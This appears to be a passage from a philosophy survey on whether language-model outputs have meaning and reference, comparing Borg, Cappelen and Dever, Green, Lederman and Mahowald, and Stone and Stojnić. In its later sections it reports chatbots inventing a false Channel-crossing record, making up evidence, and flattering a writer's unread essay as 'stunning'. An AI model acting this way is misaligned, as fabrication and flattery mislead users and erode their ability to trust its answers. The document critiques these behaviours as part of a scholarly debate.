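Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), begin with the idea that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on meaning that people have created. This can work even for new sentences. A program that picked words at random from human text might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would keep its meaning, but the sentence as a whole would be an accident, like letters blown into the sand by the wind. An LLM's output, by contrast, depends on whether its training text was intelligible. If you trained one on gibberish, it would print gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think a new sentence written by an LLM can inherit its meaning as a whole.

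Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if people wrote the same strings but meant very different things by them, a model would learn and print exactly what it does now. But those strings would still be intelligible, and an externalist would expect the model's output to take on their new meanings too, just as "water" means something different on Twin Earth.

An invented name is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This appears to be Robespierre, but nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the model had no chain of earlier uses to join. In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard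 characters, then names and describes its parts, so both the names and the things named are new.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether some human's intentions could give a model's words their reference. They argue that raters' feedback can't be essential, because models trained without it could also do the task well enough. The developers' intentions don't seem essential either, since one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but a computer could have generated the prompt at random. They consider the reader the most promising candidate. But if a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak even though it wouldn't be an English word.

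If the model has intentions, the difficulty disappears, because it named Robespierre as a person would. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this fits interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They count invented names as some evidence that models have these states. This evidence is fairly weak, because anyone who doubts that models have intentions can also doubt that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Perhaps readers just work out which person fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this option, though it means denying that apparently meaningful text is meaningful.

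Borg's appeal to well-formed sentences of an existing language only partly covers these cases. "Marion Starlight wrote a pamphlet" is good English, and we can tell from its grammar that it is about someone called Marion Starlight. But English has no convention that the name stands for Robespierre. Borg's theory could handle the picture better. If the text includes "call the left tower Bob", a rule of the language could plausibly make "Bob" stand for that tower from then on, much as "let *n* be the smallest prime" works in a proof, and her theory has room for such rules. GPT-4's text about Marion Starlight contains only a description and no such instruction, so Borg would need a further rule or would have to accept that the name has no settled referent.

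### Green's Swahili sentence

Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), replies to Koch that we don't need a causal theory of reference to explain why models' words are meaningful. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is the act of producing words as part of a language, with its vocabulary and grammar, whether or not one understands them. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing only that it is a noun followed by a verb. His words would still be about dogs, and they could be true. If dust happened to settle in the shape of that sentence, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing it.

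Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meanings. He also thinks the inference in the "stochastic parrots" critique from a lack of communicative intent to a lack of linguistic meaning is faulty.

Green's account is very close to Borg's position. Borg told Mölder that LLMs attend to syntax and context, which is roughly the sensitivity that Green requires, and both Borg and Green separate what words mean from what their producer means. Green's account also covers words like "every" and "if", which don't refer to a thing at the end of a causal chain.

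Koch answers that phatic acts do need intentions, since someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go". He adds that grammar can't connect a name to its bearer. If he made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happened to have that name, he wouldn't be referring to them, however good his grammar. The cough is a poor comparison for a chatbot, for the same reason as the ant's trail. The made-up name is a better objection. Green could reply that the word has to come from the language's vocabulary, but then he needs to explain what makes it that word. The natural explanation is that the speaker got it from people who used it, which is again an appeal to a chain.

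### Does Borg need a theory of reference?

Minimal semantics takes the meanings of words as given. Metasemantics studies why they have those meanings. Borg needs some account of this, and Kripke's chains are a good candidate for "Madrid" and "Spain", though not for "is" or "the".

Borg also needs a reason to count the chatbot's string as English. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that they could have asked whether models produce words at all, where a word is a meaningful item of a language. Put that way, their question is the one Borg faces. Millière and Buckner find inherited links and deference in her 2025 paper, which suggests that she relies on something much like Mandelkern and Linzen's account. The dispute over the aardvark therefore matters to her too. If deference requires an intention, she can't easily combine it with her view that LLMs lack thoughts of their own. She would do better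 with a kind of deference that training can provide, as Koch proposes.

For Mandelkern and Linzen, if the chatbot that writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" belongs to our linguistic community, its word "Madrid" refers to Madrid and the sentence is true. They think this is plausible but don't assert it. Borg calls the sentence meaningful without adding that condition, and it is true because Madrid is the capital.

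This comparison is inferred from the two positions. Coelho Mollo and Millière list Borg's 2025 paper alongside Mandelkern and Linzen's as part of the same debate, but that doesn't show that Borg discusses Mandelkern and Linzen's argument.

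## Cappelen and Dever on interpreting AI without a human model

Mandelkern and Linzen's account depends on whether a chatbot belongs to our linguistic community, but many AI systems don't hold conversations. A bank's credit-scoring program, for example, takes in an applicant's records and produces a score. Chatbots aren't the main subject of Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible*, which came out in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. The book asks what an output like the credit score is about, and what makes it about that.

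### Lucie's credit score

In the book's running example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a system called SmartCredit rates her a high risk. The bank can tell her that the output is an assessment of her creditworthiness, but she also wants to know what makes it one. SmartCredit is a neural network with many numerical settings that training has adjusted. Nobody wrote a rule connecting those settings with creditworthiness, and even the system's designers can't tell what the settings mean by looking at them.

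Cappelen and Dever are externalists, so they interpret an AI system by looking at its history and its connections with the world. But they think existing theories of meaning, including externalist ones, are "excessively anthropocentric". Kripke's account of names, for instance, requires each new user to intend to preserve a name's reference, a requirement based on how people pass names on. For each such human feature, they ask what it contributes, then look for something in a machine's history that contributes the same. Stone and Stojnić list candidates including design principles, training data and error signals.

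The book applies Kripke's picture to the predicate "high risk". Suppose SmartCredit's developers trained it on records of past borrowers, each marked to show whether the borrower repaid. The marks connect the output with default, and training preserves that connection in the finished network. The output can then be about the risk of default even if the network relies on odd clues, such as the hour when people shop. It can also be wrong about Lucie, whereas she would have no grounds for complaint if it were only about shopping hours.

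The output must also be about Lucie rather than somebody else, although SmartCredit may use nothing we would call a name. To explain how this is possible, Cappelen and Dever use the theory of mental files, which philosophers developed for human thought. On this theory, a person keeps something like a folder on each thing they think about, and the folder is about whatever its information comes from. The record that SmartCredit processes comes from Lucie, so it is about her even if some of it is false. If a clerk pasted a few of her neighbour's debts into it, it would presumably still be about her, because she would still be its main source.

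A state about Lucie and a state about high risk don't amount to a judgement that Lucie is a high risk, any more than a list of those words would. Something has to apply the property to the person, which philosophers call predication. One tradition treats predication as an act of the mind, but the book explains it through function, following Ruth Millikan. For Millikan, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them exist. Hearts both thump and pump blood, but only the pumping explains why animals still have them. A sign's content likewise depends on its function. Training kept the settings that sorted past borrowers correctly, so the function of SmartCredit's output is to sort applicants by risk, and it puts Lucie among the high risks.

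What counts as "correctly" depends on the training records. If they show who repaid, training selects for predicting default. If they show whom the bank's loan officers turned down, it selects for predicting refusals, and "high risk" may mean only that the officers would have refused Lucie. She can't work out from the theory which kind of records her bank used, but she can see from it why she should ask.

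### The whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for the much stronger claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, with beliefs, desires and plans. They leave consciousness aside because they think it is too hard.

Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. They add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about the topic, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. On this argument, anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions must also accept that it has most of the features of a mind.

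Cappelen and Dever offer this as an argument from evidence, and don't claim that talking in a certain way is all there is to having a mind. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though another explanation is possible. Similarly, they think, the mere possibility of a mindless system that talks like ChatGPT gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT has a mind.

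The Madrid sentence comes from Cappelen and Dever's defence of the links. The user, Adam, accepts that Claude has answered his question but denies that it knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever object that teachers infer knowledge from correct answers all the time, and that if Claude doesn't know, its run of correct answers looks like a fluke. But an atlas is also right about one capital after another, because the people who made it knew the capitals, as did the people who wrote Claude's training text. A better argument for their side is that Claude, unlike an atlas, can deal with questions its makers never thought of.

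A sceptic will reject the opening observation. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are excellent at detecting minds, and are right well over 99 per cent of the time. We correctly think that our neighbours have beliefs and our refrigerators don't. Cappelen and Dever don't count ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a serious exception. In one transcript, a vice-president who had mistaken it for a person said "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences. But people built this record by judging things like neighbours, dogs and refrigerators. Almost nothing they judged had learned to produce human writing by training on vast amounts of it, so the record is weak evidence of how well we judge a system that has.

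They set Bender and Koller's octopus aside for the same reason, saying they have no view about it and don't need one. They argue that hundreds of millions of people, over billions of exchanges, have taken ChatGPT to understand them, and that a few theorists' reactions to a "weird little story" can't outweigh that. However, Cappelen and Dever concede that Bender and Koller seem to argue mainly from a theory of meaning. That theory predicts that users will be satisfied, as the octopus's correspondent often was, so their satisfaction doesn't refute it. Cappelen and Dever's other objection is stronger. Bender and Koller count it against the octopus that it couldn't pick out a coconut if it saw one, but people often use words for things they couldn't pick out.

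This reverses the method of *Making AI Intelligible*, which used theories of reference to show how a machine's outputs could be about anything. Cappelen and Dever now say we already know that ChatGPT can talk about Paris, just as we know that people can, so a theory of reference has to fit this fact. They still favour externalism, but now count ChatGPT's abilities as evidence for it.

### Does ChatGPT aim at truth?

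Cappelen and Dever answer Borg by name, among other critics, and quote a then-forthcoming paper in which she writes that "the norm of LLM outputs is plausibility not truth". She concludes that the outputs are meaningful but that "we should not count them as assertions". To assert something is to make yourself answerable for its truth, so her conclusion is a more exact version of her advice not to trust a chatbot's word. Sarah Fisher, who wrote *Meaning* with Borg, points out that a system that produced convincing text without regard for truth would be a distinctively dangerous participant in a conversation.

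Cappelen and Dever's quickest reply is that ChatGPT is obviously competent with language, so if competence requires a concept of truth, it has one. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that ChatGPT is competent. They also point out that on deflationism, a leading theory of truth, having the concept only requires recognising that "snow is white" is true just in case snow is white, which ChatGPT does easily. But a speaker can have the concept of truth without aiming at truth, as liars do.

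Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. They assume that the people who wrote its training text were trying to say true things. In their view, these millions of separate intentions produced a largely true body of text, and training on it produced a model that writes largely true text. They compare the model to a child who picks up the habit of tracking the truth from the people around them. They explain how a network could have an aim by comparing training to evolution. The heart aims to circulate blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so, and training likewise strengthens settings that score well and weakens those that score badly. They think it would be unacceptably anthropocentric to accept that evolution can create aims while denying that training can.

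The comparison with the heart is reasonable, but it supports Borg's view more than Cappelen and Dever's. Evolution selected hearts for circulating blood. The first stage of training selects for predicting text, whether the text is true or false. Where most writers repeat a mistake, settings that reproduce it score better than settings that correct it. Lucie's case had the same problem, since a network trained on refusals learns to predict refusals rather than defaults. The writers' good intentions don't solve this problem, because a model can learn to match their words without acquiring their purpose.

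Cappelen and Dever's case is stronger for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training keeps the settings that produced correct ones. By their own standard, a model trained this way aims at something close to truth in those subjects. Borg's description fits better when a user asks whether an essay is any good.

Borg also mentions that LLMs make up evidence for their false claims. Cappelen and Dever reply that humans are unreliable too. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever describe asking ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It credited a Dave Yeates with walking across the seabed at low tide in 1975, in about five hours. When they then asked whether anyone could cross on foot, it answered no. They suggest that ChatGPT may have such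 a strong compulsion to do what people ask that it answers even when no true answer is available.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the errors show that ChatGPT has no mind, but not to Borg, who needs only the claim that chatbots put something else ahead of truth. A chatbot with the compulsion that Cappelen and Dever describe would do that. An eight-year-old who would rather invent a record than admit to not knowing one has a mind, but we don't rely on that child for records. Current models are much less likely to be fooled by the question about the Channel. This suggests that they are more reliable, but it doesn't show whether they aim at truth or have become better at something that usually coincides with it.

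### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić think we can accept that chatbots' outputs are meaningful without attributing minds to chatbots. They describe a conflict between three claims: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT has intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, even when a human produces it.

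Stone and Stojnić have two main reasons for doubting that chatbots have the right intentions. First, intending something means committing to it and no longer considering some alternatives, whereas a chatbot's training teaches it to choose whatever text scores best. Second, the scores are given to pieces of text and may have little to do with what the text conveys. Training might, for example, favour the word "yes", so that if a user said she thought P was right when the answer was Q, the chatbot would reply "Yes, it's Q." They also complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system.

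Stone and Stojnić's own account builds on their point about "rats" and "cats" that people utter whichever word their mental vocabulary selects. In most psychological models of speech, a concept activates an entry in that vocabulary along with some related entries, and the most active one is selected, even if it is wrong. The entry belongs to a particular word because a chain of earlier speakers connects it with whoever coined the word. An LLM also selects items it has learned from people's uses of them, so Stone and Stojnić think its words have the same histories and meanings as ours.

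Borg could use this account because, unlike Kripke's, it doesn't require an intention to preserve reference. Stone and Stojnić treat the pet aardvark's name as a new word spelled like the emperor's. They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second.

They also have an answer for names that a model invents, such as GPT-4's "Marion Starlight". Suppose a friend makes up that name for the revolutionary politician Paul Barras, but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre's life. Stone and Stojnić think the friend's text is about Robespierre. This is less certain than they suggest, because Luke's sentence was about Peano even though his description fitted Gödel. The friend may likewise have said false things about Barras. They could reply that "Peano" already had a bearer when Luke used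 it, whereas "Marion Starlight" did not.

Their treatment of demonstratives offers Borg the kind of rule she needs for "that bottle". The ranking they use to explain "her" in the Thatcher sentence also applies to words like "that", and it changes during a conversation, depending partly on how the sentences connect. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz poked him because of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence is a comparison of two things that happened to Stanley. Stone and Stojnić argue that pointing also works by convention, so pointing at a bottle would raise it in the ranking whatever the speaker had in mind. The rules work less well for a row of identical bottles when nobody points. They may select no bottle, and Borg would then have to accept that the sentence has no complete content. Chatbots rarely face this problem, because the things they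 refer to have usually come up in the conversation.

Stone and Stojnić still give context a larger role than Borg does. Borg thinks context affects the literal content of only a few expressions, while they think it affects a great many, but always through rules of the language.

Stone and Stojnić call meaning a "low bar". To illustrate this, they imagine the same conversation being produced by human workers secretly writing the replies, by a simple program that finds relevant passages and stitches them together, and by an LLM. They hold that the words mean the same in every case, so a user or critic can assess them in the same way.

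For them, calling an output meaningful doesn't mean endorsing it. ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that her essay was "stunning" without having read it. Stone and Stojnić would object to such flattery even from a system that had read the essay and found it stunning, because flattery encourages people to overrate the product and use it compulsively. Borg mainly warns that a chatbot may tell you something false. Stone and Stojnić also warn about true sentences that manipulate people, which a user can't guard against by checking the facts. Their view is the closest to Borg's among those considered so far, but their bibliography doesn't list her, so the comparison is inferred.

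The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod also argues that LLM outputs can be meaningful even though the models lack mental states. Grindrod applies Millikan's theory of function and Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, and stresses that words, unlike thoughts, can depend on an existing language for their content.

### What divides Borg from Cappelen and Dever

Borg agrees with Cappelen and Dever that a chatbot's words have their ordinary meanings, but they disagree about whether the theory of meaning must change to allow this. Cappelen and Dever think AI shows that the theory is modelled too closely on human beings. Borg applies a theory she developed for human language and sees no obvious need to revise it. They disagree partly because they began with different machines, Cappelen and Dever with SmartCredit and Borg with chatbots. Whatever SmartCredit's internal states represent, they aren't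 English sentences, so a theory of English sentences can't tell us what they are about, whereas a chatbot's sentences can take their content from English. But if deference normally requires an intention, Borg will also have to remove a human element from the theory.

The larger disagreement is over whether meaningful output is evidence of a mind. Cappelen and Dever start from the claim that ChatGPT *answers* our questions. Borg can say that the sentence on the screen answers the question without agreeing that the chatbot did any answering. The sentence's meaning isn't enough to show that it did, because the program that stitches passages together would also produce meaningful sentences. If chatbots' outputs are evidence of minds, the evidence must be how varied and apt those outputs are. Borg could accept that evidence, but her argument that the sentences are meaningful doesn't depend on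 it.

According to *Going Whole Hog*, a chatbot that answers a user with "Madrid is the capital of Spain" asserts, believes and knows that Madrid is the capital. The method of *Making AI Intelligible* supports a weaker conclusion, that "Madrid" refers to Madrid because of the history behind the training text. Stone and Stojnić hold that the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, but they leave open whether the chatbot means it. Borg holds that the sentence is meaningful and true but isn't an assertion.

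Cappelen and Dever discuss Borg in print. In the lines they quote from her paper, she states her view of plausibility and assertion but doesn't mention Cappelen and Dever, so the rest of this comparison is inferred from the two positions.
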